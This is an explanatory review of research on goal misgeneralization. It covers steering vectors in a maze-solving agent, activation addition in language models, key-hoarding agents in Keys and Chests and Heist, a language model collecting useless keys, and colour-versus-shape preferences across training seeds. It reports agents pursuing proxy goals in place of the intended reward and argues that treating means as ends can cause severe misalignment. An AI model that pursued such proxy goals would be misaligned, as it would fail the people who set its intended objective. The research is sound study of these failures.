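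Turner also made a "top-right vector". Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when the highest square it could reach there was closer to the corner of the picture. Turner therefore opened a path to that corner and subtracted the network's activations on the original maze from its activations on the altered one.

Adding the top-right vector drew the mouse to the corner, including in mazes where it would otherwise have stopped well short. In one maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect and adding all of it had a strong one. Multiplying the vector by five did little more, and multiplying it by 20 made the mouse's moves stop making sense. The vector often carried over to other mazes, although vectors from small mazes could send the mouse on strange routes in large ones. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

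Adding the top-right vector works, but subtracting it does almost nothing, which is the reverse of the cheese vector. Turner had no explanation for this. One commenter proposed that the vector changes the network's representation of the maze, so that the mouse moves as if a path to the corner were open.

That proposal could account for both asymmetries. The cheese is normally in the picture, so an edit can remove its signal but can add little to it. A path to the extreme corner is normally missing, so an edit can add the signal for one, but there is normally no signal to remove. If this is right, subtracting the top-right vector should have an effect in mazes that already have such a path.

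### Where the cheese is, or wanting it

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as part of the network's representation of a goal. A reader of the team's first write-up objected that channel 55 may only encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief but not the agent's desire for the cheese, and channel 55 does change when the cheese moves. On this reading, editing the channel would be like giving someone the wrong address for a café, which sends them to the wrong street without changing how much they want coffee.

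Turner replied that changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is counts as redirecting its cheese-seeking motivation. On this view, a motivation is whatever part of the network's computation draws the mouse towards a target, whose location depends on the cheese's location if there is any cheese. Such a computation must consist of steps that are not themselves motivations, so each step, examined alone, will seem only to keep track of information.

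The team also gave an empirical reason, which is that different cheese-tracking channels seem to encourage the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 works only in certain parts of the maze. Each channel might therefore trigger its own conditional tendency to seek cheese.

Turner is right that no single activation is a desire. But the definition is so broad that it also covers the yellow pixels that show the cheese. Those pixels start the computation, and moving them redirects the mouse, yet nobody would say they are part of what the mouse wants. The difference between channels 42 and 55 shows that later layers use the two signals differently, which they could do even if both encoded only location.

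The distinction also matters in practice. The reader argued that editing a more capable agent's beliefs would not control it reliably, because a given change in belief would not dependably produce a given kind of behavior. Turner agreed, and said the work was interesting mainly for what it showed about how learned motivations are structured.

Other parts of the network carry different signals. A follow-up on the same agent, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined the last convolutional layer, close to the output. It used two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the route to the cheese starts upwards in one and to the right in the other. Rotating both mazes gave eight versions. The activations of channel 121 added up to 36.7 and 35.3 in the two versions where the route started upwards, and to no more than 10.4 in the other six. Channel 73 showed the same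 pattern for routes that started to the right.

When the cheese was in its training region, a high total in either channel almost always meant the cheese lay in that channel's direction. When the cheese was elsewhere, the totals often pointed to the top-right corner instead. At decision squares where channel 73 was high, the mouse went right 98 per cent of the time, but the cheese was to the right only 33 per cent of the time. These channels seem to encode the next move, whether it leads to the cheese or the corner.

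The follow-up then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, and the mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of them, up from 40 per cent. The mouse rarely needs to go up in those mazes, so the result shows that the channel pushes it upwards, but not that removing the channel would improve the agent in general.

The agent therefore has channels halfway through the network that mostly mark where the cheese is, and channels near the end that mostly mark which way to go. Whatever corresponds to wanting the cheese is probably in the layers between them, which turn a location into a direction and lead the agent to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Nobody has worked out how those layers do this.

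Channels can also encode what the agent is going to do with an object at a given location, whereas channel 55 encodes only where an object is. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* studied a network with memory that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto target squares. A high activation at a location in one of the network's "path channels" means that the agent will push a box at that location in the channel's direction when the time comes. The network builds these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

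### An experiment that could tell them apart

In the maze game, the mouse uses the cheese's location only to reach the cheese, so a false belief about the location and a redirected desire produce the same path. Separating the two would require a game in which the agent uses the location for two purposes, such as one that rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese when the walls are green and for keeping away from it when they are red.

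An edit that changes only the cheese's believed location should then move both the place the mouse approaches when the walls are green and the place it avoids when they are red. An edit that changes only the desire should change how eagerly the mouse approaches the cheese when the walls are green, but not how it avoids the cheese when they are red. After that edit, a linear probe on later layers should still read the cheese's true position.

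If an edit changes the mouse's desire for cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is in the ordinary maze, and strengthening that desire should make the mouse accept longer detours than usual. But the cheese vector carries over only to cheese within about two squares of where it was when the vector was computed, and adding the vector usually changes nothing. On the present evidence, the objection is mostly right about the cheese vector, and probably about channel 55 as well.

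The edits still help show which feature the agent's goal attached to. In CoinRun, it is unclear whether the network encodes a misplaced coin. The maze network does encode where the cheese is and uses that information, and the mouse often heads for the place an edited signal indicates, even when there is no cheese there. So the agent does pursue cheese, among other things, although many of its choices still depend on position. Researchers have since tried similar edits in Heist, another Procgen game.

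### Steering vectors in language models

The maze team borrowed the idea of a steering vector from research on language models, where Subramani and colleagues had used the term in 2022. The maze results then encouraged further research on language models. In January 2023, after seeing the cheese vector work in a few mazes, Turner gave a 60 per cent probability that the same arithmetic could quickly change a language model's values without retraining.

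Later that year, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues published *Activation Addition*, which applied the method to language models such as GPT-2. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", took the difference between the activations, and added a multiple of it to the model's activations as it generated text. This shifted the text toward the first prompt. A later version, contrastive activation addition, averages the difference over many pairs of examples, so the peculiarities of any one pair matter less.

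Larger tests have found the method much less dependable than the early examples suggested. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which Tan and colleagues applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat, using test questions about many behaviours. The effect varied greatly between inputs, and on a significant portion of them the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour. Part of the problem was that the models favoured particular answers, such as "A" over "B", even though the training data were balanced between them.

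Some behaviours were much easier to steer than others, and these were largely the same in both models, so the difficulty seems to depend more on the behaviour and its examples than on the model. The vectors also had weaker effects when Tan and colleagues added instructions that supported or opposed the behaviour. The vectors carried over best when the model showed the behaviour without steering, which makes them less promising for giving a model a goal it doesn't have.

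In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues looked for the causes of unreliable steering. They made steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite. No type was clearly best, and vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions depending on the type of prompt.

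Braun and colleagues compared directions using cosine similarity, which for two vectors a and b is (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Steering worked better when the activation differences from individual training examples had higher cosine similarity, and when the activations for examples with and without the behaviour were further apart. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when the network doesn't represent the behaviour by a single coherent direction.

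The cheese vector's failure to carry over to distant cheese fits that conclusion. Cheese in two distant places changes different parts of the 16-by-16 grids, so the two cheese vectors probably have little in common, and their average would not hide the cheese well in either place. The team could find this limit by moving the cheese in the maze. Behaviours such as honesty have no position on a screen, so researchers have to test a vector on many different inputs to measure how far it carries over. The average effect isn't enough, because it can be positive even when the vector has the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs.

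## Keys, chests and gems: agents with more than one target

The end wall in CoinRun and the corner in the maze are where the reward happens to be, but they play no part in earning it. Other proxies help the agent earn the reward, as a key does when the reward is in a locked chest. The agent needs a key to open the chest, so it makes sense for training to encourage key collecting. But the agent may keep collecting keys after more of them are no longer useful.

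Matthew Barnett proposed a game to test this in September 2019, a few days after Evan Hubinger called for experiments of this kind. The agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up a key by walking onto it, and opens a chest by walking onto it while holding a key, which uses up both. Any key opens any chest, and only opening chests earns reward. In training, keys are scarce and chests are plentiful, so an agent on its way to the next key will nearly always run into a chest. Barnett expected the agent to learn to collect keys, and to keep collecting them in levels with many keys and few chests.

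### What the agent did

Koch and colleagues adapted Heist to make the game Keys and Chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. On the test levels, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them while chests stayed closed.

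The researchers describe the behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A reader of their forum post suggested "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" instead. If that is right, the agent should turn to the chests once the maze has no keys left. The episodes with the inventory fit the researchers' description better, but they may also reflect some loss of skill, because an agent that runs at a picture it cannot reach is not collecting keys competently.

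A chart in the appendix to the 2022 version of the study shows that, during training, the agent's average return was much lower on the test levels than on the training levels. The number of chests an agent can open is limited by whichever is scarcer, keys or chests, so swapping the two numbers leaves the highest possible score unchanged. If the test levels were made by this swap, the gap comes from the agent's behaviour.

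### What unneeded keys cost

Suppose a test level has four keys and two chests, every walk from one object to the next takes 10 steps, and each chest is worth 1. With CoinRun's discount factor of 0.999 per step, a chest opened at step 20 contributes 0.999²⁰, or 0.980.

| Order of visits | Chests open at step | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Key, chest, key, chest | 20 and 40 | 1.941 |
| Key, chest, three keys, chest | 20 and 60 | 1.922 |
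| Four keys, then two chests | 50 and 60 | 1.893 |
| Key, chest, then only keys until time runs out | 20 | 0.980 |

Collecting every key before the last chest lowers the reward by about 1 per cent, and collecting them all before the first chest lowers it by about 2.5 per cent, whereas never reaching the second chest halves it. Delay alone is therefore unlikely to explain a large drop in test reward, and the agent probably left chests unopened in many episodes.

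The example also shows why a few levels with surplus keys might not remove the habit. If the agent still opens every chest in those levels, training has only a very small loss to correct.

### How a means can become a goal

Koch and colleagues point out that a difficult objective usually has many sub-goals, and that these often occur more frequently or are easier to predict than the objective. In Keys and Chests, the gap between keys collected and chests opened is widest early in training, when an unskilled agent picks up keys it never uses. A skilled agent in a level with few keys uses nearly all of them, so it collects keys and opens chests about equally often.

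For a skilled agent, the order of events may matter more than their frequency. Suppose the agent has an even chance of finding a key, and a chest is always five steps beyond the key. An accurate critic estimates the coming reward at about 0.5 before the agent finds the key and about 0.995 afterwards. Picking up the key beats the estimate by about 0.5, but opening the chest doesn't beat it, because the estimate already includes the chest's reward. PPO reinforces actions that turn out better than estimated, so much of the reinforcement goes to the moves that led to the key.

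Counting keys also predicts reward very well on the training levels. With K keys and C chests, the agent can open at most min(K, C) chests. This maximum is K in training, where there are always fewer keys than chests, and C on the test levels. A network has to compare the two numbers to handle both kinds of level, but the training levels don't require this comparison. Koch and colleagues suggest that a larger network may be less likely to learn a proxy when the true reward is hard to predict, because it can model that reward better.

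Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the same failure in their own version of the game, which had 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest. They defined the proxy goal as rewarding both collecting keys and opening chests. Standard training produced agents that pursued this proxy goal when levels with surplus keys made up less than about 10 per cent of the training levels.

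That is about the same share as they needed in the maze with cheese in the corner. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy was to reach the dish, 1 per cent was enough. A means to the reward was harder to unlearn than an object that accompanied it, but no harder than a position. The games also differ in other ways, so three thresholds are not enough to show whether a means to the reward is an especially persistent proxy.

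These agents saw the whole maze, so the failure doesn't depend on a restricted view. One reader of Barnett's proposal had expected the failure to be more likely in an agent that saw only the squares around it, since an agent with a full view can more easily learn to take the nearest key to the nearest chest. A restricted view may still make the failure worse.

### When a small confusion does a lot of harm

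*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even slightly confusing instrumental goals (means) with terminal goals (ends) can lead to severe misalignment, so valuing keys slightly too much could do more harm than the small losses in the table suggest. An environment is susceptible if the agent can't often visit states with high reward, but can often visit other states that have high value (the reward that can still follow from a state) and produce much less reward than average.

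A variation on Keys and Chests shows how this can happen. An agent with one key stands next to a chest worth 1, in a game without a time limit. Its goal is almost right, but it also counts each step with a key in hand as worth a small amount ε. Opening the chest uses up the key and brings 1. Keeping the key for ever brings

ε + 0.999ε + 0.999²ε + … = ε / (1 − 0.999) = 1,000ε.

If ε is more than 0.001, the agent does better by its own goal when it never opens the chest, because each chest gives reward only once and the agent can hold a key for as long as it likes. Koch and colleagues' agent did open chests, so either its goal was not this extreme or its preference was for picking up keys, not for having them.

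### Keys without locks

In ordinary Heist, a level has up to three locks, and the agent must collect the keys in a fixed order (blue, green, then red) and open the lock of each key's colour before it can reach a gem. A master's student at the University of Cape Town studied how a network trained on this game selects its current target. The work built on the idea that certain channels in the maze agent track the cheese. The results come from a forum report that summarizes the student's thesis, and nobody has yet repeated them in another game or network.

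The student trained a small network with five convolutional layers for about 800 million steps, using PPO and an unlimited supply of levels. It mastered the game, averaging a reward of 9.99. The student then built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and put the three keys and the gem in separate arms. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first about 93 per cent of the time.

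This is clearer evidence than the hoarding in Keys and Chests that a key can attract an agent even when it opens nothing. It still doesn't show whether the agent pursues blue keys regardless of their use or its network doesn't detect that the locks are missing. In training, the agent had to collect any blue key on the screen first, so going to the blue key whenever there was one worked in every level.

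When the student replayed one path through a T-shaped maze with each of the four objects at its end, the same channels responded to all four. Their average activations rose and fell together along the path, with correlations of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next, but at a different level for each object. The network therefore did not seem to have a separate channel for each object.

If the level of activation encodes the target, changing the level should change where the agent goes. The student added the same constant to every activation in a layer and ran the agent in the cross-shaped maze.

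| Layer edited | Constant added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key in 93% of trials |
| Fifth convolutional layer | +4.8 | Green key in 94% |
| Fifth convolutional layer | −5.8 | Red key in 52% |
| Second convolutional layer | +0.30 | Red key in 75% |
| Second convolutional layer | +0.40 | Gem in 12% |

The agent could still navigate after these edits, which worked far better than steering vectors made for particular objects. The gem was hardest to reach by editing later layers. Edits to the first layer sent the agent there in up to 50 per cent of trials, compared with 3 per cent for the fifth. However, the student could not predict which object a given constant would lead to. The red key needed a negative constant in one layer and a positive one in another, which is hard to reconcile with a simple scale from the first target to the last.

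The activations over an episode suggest a partial explanation. In the fifth layer, they were strongly negative in the parts of the maze where the agent still had to go, and rose close to zero around each object once the agent had collected it. One channel's average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. Adding a positive constant may therefore make the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This doesn't explain why adding a negative constant would lead the agent to the red key, and the student only guesses at the reason.

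A further edit held the activations at zero in three arms of the cross, and the agent then went to the remaining arm every time. When the student shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the edited arms, whatever they contained. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce the effect. Zero is within the normal range of these activations, so this edit is better evidence of how the network normally works than the edits that used large constants. But it only changes whether the agent treats a place as worth visiting, and doesn't show how the network comes to rank blue above green, or keys above the gem.

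The student also trained linear probes to read the current target from each layer. They were right 96.6 per cent of the time in the second convolutional layer and 99.3 per cent in the one labelled third. This is weaker evidence of a represented goal than it looks, because the keys have a fixed order and a probe could work out the next one from which keys are left on the screen. Testing the probes in the cross-shaped maze, on the trials where the agent did not go to the blue key first, would show whether their output matches the agent's choice or the usual order.

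Editing an agent's instrumental goals directly has proved difficult in a more complicated game. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* studied a network with 5 million parameters in Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Using probes to find and redirect the agent's instrumental goals had little success, but retraining a small subset of the weights could change which rewards the agent maximized. The post concludes that the agent has reflexes tied to goals, some of which can be redirected, but no long-range reasoning towards a goal that could be redirected. If so, the agent may have no plan that includes a key as a means, and may just have learned to approach certain objects in certain situations.

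### Testing whether the key is still a means

Keys and Chests could be used to test whether an agent collects keys only to open chests. One could place a chest nearby and another key further away, and vary how many keys the agent holds and how many chests are left. If keys are only a means, the agent should stop making detours for them once it has one for each remaining chest. If keys are a goal in themselves, the detours should continue. Barnett suggested a broader comparison with two scripted agents, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible, to see which the trained agent resembles more.

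Neither test distinguishes a desire for keys from an inability to count, since nothing in training taught the agent to compare the two numbers. Training another agent on a mixture of levels would show whether the network can learn the comparison. If it can, the original agent hoards because of its training levels, not because of a limit of the network.

The test also needs a control without the key, because an agent may pass through the key's square for other reasons. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included one in an experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that had to reach a goal square in a maze presented as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key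 in 17 per cent of runs. Only about 3 per cent of its moves were not optimal, but 75 per cent of those went towards the key.

In another maze, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent in an identical maze without the key. The researchers had not trained the model on these mazes, so no reward there could have taught it to collect keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it learned to associate keys with progress in games during its earlier training. If so, a pretrained network can start a new task with a tendency to pursue a means that the task doesn't need.

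## Colour or shape: what changes when the same agent is retrained

When the coin or the cheese always lies in the same place, the agent's goal can attach to the object or to the place. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at a random spot in every maze, so the agent could not learn to go to a fixed place. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead, so the agent could match its old target in colour or in shape, but not in both.

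The agent went to the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time (102 episodes), excluding mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. Agents trained with other seeds behaved the same way. In an earlier version of the experiment, an agent trained on a yellow gem chose a yellow star over a red gem.

Such agents may prefer colour to shape, perhaps because a single pixel shows a colour, whereas a network has to work out a shape from several pixels. Research on image classifiers offers some support. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on pictures of simple objects whose colour, shape, size and orientation predicted the label equally well, then tested them on pictures where these cues disagreed. Colour was by far the strongest cue in all three kinds of network they tried, and the ranking barely changed over ten runs with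 different initial weights. They argue that this is because colour has a shorter description than the other cues, and far more settings of a network's weights implement a simple rule than a complicated one.

Networks trained on photographs gave the opposite result. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied a test from research on how children learn words to networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks saw an object, a second object that matched it in shape and a third that matched it in colour. Fifteen networks that differed only in their random seed chose the shape match 62.8 per cent of the time on average, and 95.8 per cent on a second set of pictures. Ritter and colleagues attribute this partly to ImageNet, where shape is presumably the better guide to what an object is. They also stress how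 much the preference varied between networks with nearly identical accuracy. But the standard deviation on the first set was 4.9 percentage points, which is only two or three of its 50 test items.

### Lines that the agent could not see

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek followed up the maze result by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes. They first found faults in the original images. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. At that size, a square of the maze can be only two or three pixels wide, and a thin line may disappear. In a sample of 100 levels, lines were invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. The yellow of the gem also differed slightly from the yellow of the line, and the red line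 had a few yellow pixels on it.

This matters because an agent can't choose a line that isn't in its picture. Suppose the two objects vanish independently and an agent with no preference goes to whichever one it can see. It would see only the gem in 40 per cent of mazes and only the line in 10 per cent. In the other 50 per cent it would see both or neither and choose at random, so it would take the gem 65 per cent of the time overall. The fault could therefore have inflated the figure of 89 per cent, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

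Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours and used only 5-by-5 mazes, in which both objects stay visible. They removed dead ends, so the agent never had to cross one object to reach the other, and ended the episode when the agent touched either. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to train the same agent hundreds of times.

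Each agent was tested on the same 1,000 new levels. The first measure was how often it reached a given object before the other. The second was average episode length, used as a measure of skill. A trained agent needed about 4 steps and a random one 96.

To measure accidental contacts, the researchers used an invisible object, as in the CoinRun baseline. An agent heading for a yellow line touched the object in about 20 per cent of episodes, so they counted 80 per cent as a full preference. Their first agent chose the yellow gem over the red line 81 per cent of the time, so the original result still held with the better pictures.

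### A green line instead of a red one

Next they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem and kept their skill, while several had no preference. So far, retraining seemed to confirm the preference for colour over shape.

The same 100 agents then had to choose between a green line and the yellow gem. Many now preferred the line, others still preferred the gem, and both groups remained fully capable. If the agents had simply preferred yellow, replacing one non-yellow colour with another should have made no difference. With a blue line, the agents preferred the gem again, and some of them lost skill.

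The pixel values suggest why. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, the red, green and blue colour channels, and each number lies between 0 and 255. The redrawn objects have these values:

| Object | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |

Yellow is red plus green, so on a black background an agent can use the red channel, the green channel or both to find a yellow line, and it gets the same reward in each case.

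Suppose an agent uses only the green channel. In the original test, it can detect the yellow gem but not the red line, so it goes to the gem, and an observer concludes that it prefers colour. When the choice is between a green line and a yellow gem, it can detect both, and the line looks exactly as the yellow line did in training. If the agent goes to the line, the observer concludes that it prefers shape. An agent that uses only the red channel does the reverse, taking the red line in the first test and the gem in the second.

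Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the agent's apparent preference between colour and shape comes mainly from an arbitrary choice of colour channel. The channel can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gem and the green line are equally bright in the green channel. An agent that looked only for brightness there would have no reason to prefer the line, so the trained agent must also respond to something else about the line, such as its shape or the number of pixels it covers.

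This account also helps explain the difference from Scimeca and colleagues' classifiers, which had to tell several colours apart to use colour as a cue. In the maze every goal was yellow, so in training the network only had to tell the goal from the background, the walls and the mouse, and one channel could be enough for that.

### Testing the channel explanation

In the tests so far, the mazes had the game's usual textured backgrounds. Any agents that relied on the red channel should have preferred the red line to the gem, but no such group appeared. The researchers suspected the textures were the cause. Their colours are unevenly spread over the three channels, which can make an object easier to pick out in one channel than another. When the researchers trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike.

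These agents also chose between a red line and a green line. They split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which would fit with their using both channels. Agents that preferred the red line lost some skill, while those that preferred the green line did not. The colours of the walls or the mouse may explain the difference.

If the channel explanation is right, an individual agent that relies on green should prefer both the green line and the yellow gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used linear regression to predict agents' second preference from their first. The first preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56, a correlation of about 0.75), which was a weaker relation than they had expected.

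Some of the remaining 44 per cent comes from agents that don't fit the explanation. Agent-8894, named after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that relied on green alone would have missed the red line and gone to the gem. Agent-8894 may have learned to look for lines, with a weaker preference for green.

The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. Only one colour channel shows that target, so they expected the agents to share a preference. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each, and this split remains unexplained. In other tests these agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, and the researchers suggest that the agents may have mistaken those lines for walls. A yellow line contains green, so the same confusion might have led some agents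 to avoid it, but nobody has tested this.

All of this evidence comes from behaviour. A more direct test would blank out one colour channel of the input while an agent looked for an ordinary yellow line. An agent that relied on green should fail without the green channel but not without the red one. Researchers could then compare this result with the agent's choices between objects.

### 512 agents and a few strange ones

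White is red, green and blue together, so a white line on black gives an agent still more ways to find its target. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on one, again changing only the seed, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. They then searched the results for unusual agents, partly with software for detecting outliers. Among those they found were:

- Agent-439, the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable;
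- Agent-56 and Agent-3824, which did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow line, as if they ignored the blue channel;
- Agent-2505, which had no colour preference and was highly capable in every test;
- Agent-9510, which lost much of its skill when a maze contained two white lines;
- Agent-2875, which did worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but strongly favoured purple lines.

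Searching through 22 numbers for each of 512 agents will always turn up some extremes. But each preference is measured over 1,000 levels, so chance in the testing shifts it by only one or two percentage points, far too little to produce a strong preference like Agent-439's. Agent-6406 seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but the researchers dismiss this cycle as chance because the preferences were all between 45 and 50 per cent.

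The study estimates the frequency of such outliers at about 1 in 500. This estimate is loose for any particular kind of outlier, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The outliers also differ in how much they matter. Agent-2875 fails visibly, whereas Agent-439 goes efficiently to an object of the wrong shape and looks like any other agent on the mazes it trained on.

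### What one trained agent can show

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the general problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records, they found that an arbitrary choice such as the random seed could change how a system behaved under new conditions. They contrast this with training data that favour the wrong cue, such as ink marks doctors have drawn around suspicious skin lesions. In that case, every training run should produce the same fault.

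Agreement between runs doesn't show that the training data determined which feature the goal attaches to. The CoinRun agents agreed across ten seeds even though their data left this open, so their agreement must come from a bias of the network and the algorithm. It is good evidence of what that training procedure produces, but not of what the reward required.

The number of seeds needed depends on the claim. A few runs can establish what usually happens, but if 1 agent in 512 behaves like Agent-439, someone who trains ten agents has about a 2 per cent chance of seeing one. The detailed findings about particular channels in the maze and Heist networks mostly come from one trained network each, so another seed might put the same information in other channels or represent it differently. Brown and Young, who later found that shape outweighed colour in their maze agents, used one seed for each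 training history.

In the textured mazes, nearly all the agents responded to the red line in the same way, and their differences appeared only when the line turned green. Repeating one test with more seeds would therefore not have been enough, but the researchers had varied the seed and the test together.

The labels people use for features can also mislead. "Colour against shape" describes what a person sees in the original test, but an agent that uses only the green channel detects only one object, so it faces no conflict between the two features. It is therefore worth checking whether an agent's network distinguishes two features, for example by changing one colour channel at a time, before asking which one the agent prefers.

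Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their simplified maze may not be varied enough for agents to learn meaningful generalizations. They expect more complex agents that work from images to show real preferences between colour and shape, even if the maze agents did not. Objects in photographs rarely have pure colours that vanish from a colour channel, so this mechanism may be limited to toy problems. Variation between seeds is less likely to be limited in this way. They point to a set of BERT language models that differed only in their seeds and included clear outliers on a test of gender bias.

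### Seeds in pretrained networks

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) examines how the seed affects a network that is trained first on broad data and then on a particular task. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small networks on statements about distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities. They then fine-tuned each network to calculate angles, using either four cities in the Americas or four cities elsewhere, and tested it on mixtures of the two groups. The networks' final pretraining losses were within 5 per cent of one another, but their accuracy on the mixtures ranged from 7 to 50 per cent.

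The pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed, except for networks near the borderline between success and failure. Good results depended on the combination of initial weights and data order, not on either alone. Yang and Park raised the accuracy of two of the weak networks to 27 and 28 per cent by training the networks' internal activations to match those of a strong network. Training them to match the strong network's outputs didn't help. Two pretrained networks can therefore give nearly the same answers and still learn different things from the same further training.

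*PolyPythias* (2025) is more reassuring about pretraining itself. It compares 50 runs of the Pythia language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters, and reports highly consistent training across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. But when Yang and Park fine-tuned the Pythia models on facts about invented people, accuracy on questions that required combining two facts varied between seeds, from 21 to 32 per cent in models with 160 million parameters and from 30 to 54 per cent in the largest.

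These are differences in skill, not in goals, and the models are tiny by current standards. Testing whether a frontier model's goals also depend on its seed would require repeating its training many times, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider infeasible. They advise treating an explanation of such a model's behaviour as specific to that trained model, since the explanation might not hold if the model were retrained.

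## Predicting an agent's preferences from its training history

Retraining an agent with a new seed can change its preferences, but they may still depend largely on what it trained on. Brown and Young trained maze agents on different goals, often one goal after another, and tried to predict each agent's choices from its list of training goals.

### From 108 agents to 298

The mazes are 8 by 8 squares, and each square has a 20 per cent chance of being a wall. The agent sees the whole maze as an image with 16 by 16 pixels per square, so objects don't vanish, as the thin lines did in the Procgen maze. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other move. The episode ends when it reaches the goal object or after 200 steps.

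Each training goal is a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring, which makes 12 possible objects. The researchers trained one agent on each object, using PPO for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of every agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects. They skipped blue goals in this stage because red and blue each occupy a single colour channel, so blue would have repeated the results for red. This produced 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two. To develop their predictive model, the researchers added 190 agents trained with a distractor, a second object that had no effect on the reward, for a total of 298.

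Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either. They added a colour that no training goal had (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond), which gave 24 objects and 276 pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair. It had only earned reward for one object at a time, so its training reward did not determine which object it should choose in most of these pairs.

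### One score per object

The agents might have behaved erratically in these tests, or simply looked for their latest goal. To find out whether their choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, as chess organizations do for players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the probability that the agent reaches A before B, given that it reaches one of them, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

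An agent therefore has a 76 per cent chance of choosing an object that scores 200 points more than the other. Reaching neither object counts as a third option with a score of zero, so an agent usually avoids an object with a negative score.

This method uses 24 scores in place of 276 comparisons, which works only if the choices fit a ranking. It would fail for an agent that preferred red crosses to blue rings, blue rings to black diamonds, and black diamonds to red crosses. The researchers fitted each agent's scores to three-quarters of its pairs and used them to predict the rest. Among the held-out pairs that weren't near-ties, the scores identified the preferred object in 89.73 per cent. Some of the errors are probably noise, because a split of 55 to 45 was enough for a pair to count, and 100 episodes can't reliably distinguish that from an even split.

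A consistent ranking doesn't mean the network computes a score for each object. The ranking also describes averages over many mazes. The mouse that Mini and colleagues studied was less likely to go for cheese when the path to it was long, and such an agent could still have a consistent ranking once the distances averaged out.

### Three patterns in what the agents prefer

The researchers measured how much an agent valued a feature by averaging the agent's scores for all objects with that feature. They looked for patterns in the 108 agents that had trained without distractors.

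Training made some features more attractive than others. The agent that trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent that trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Across the 12 one-stage agents, shapes generally influenced preferences more than colours did. The cross had the strongest influence and black had the weakest. The walls are also black, so black is a poor sign of where the goal is.

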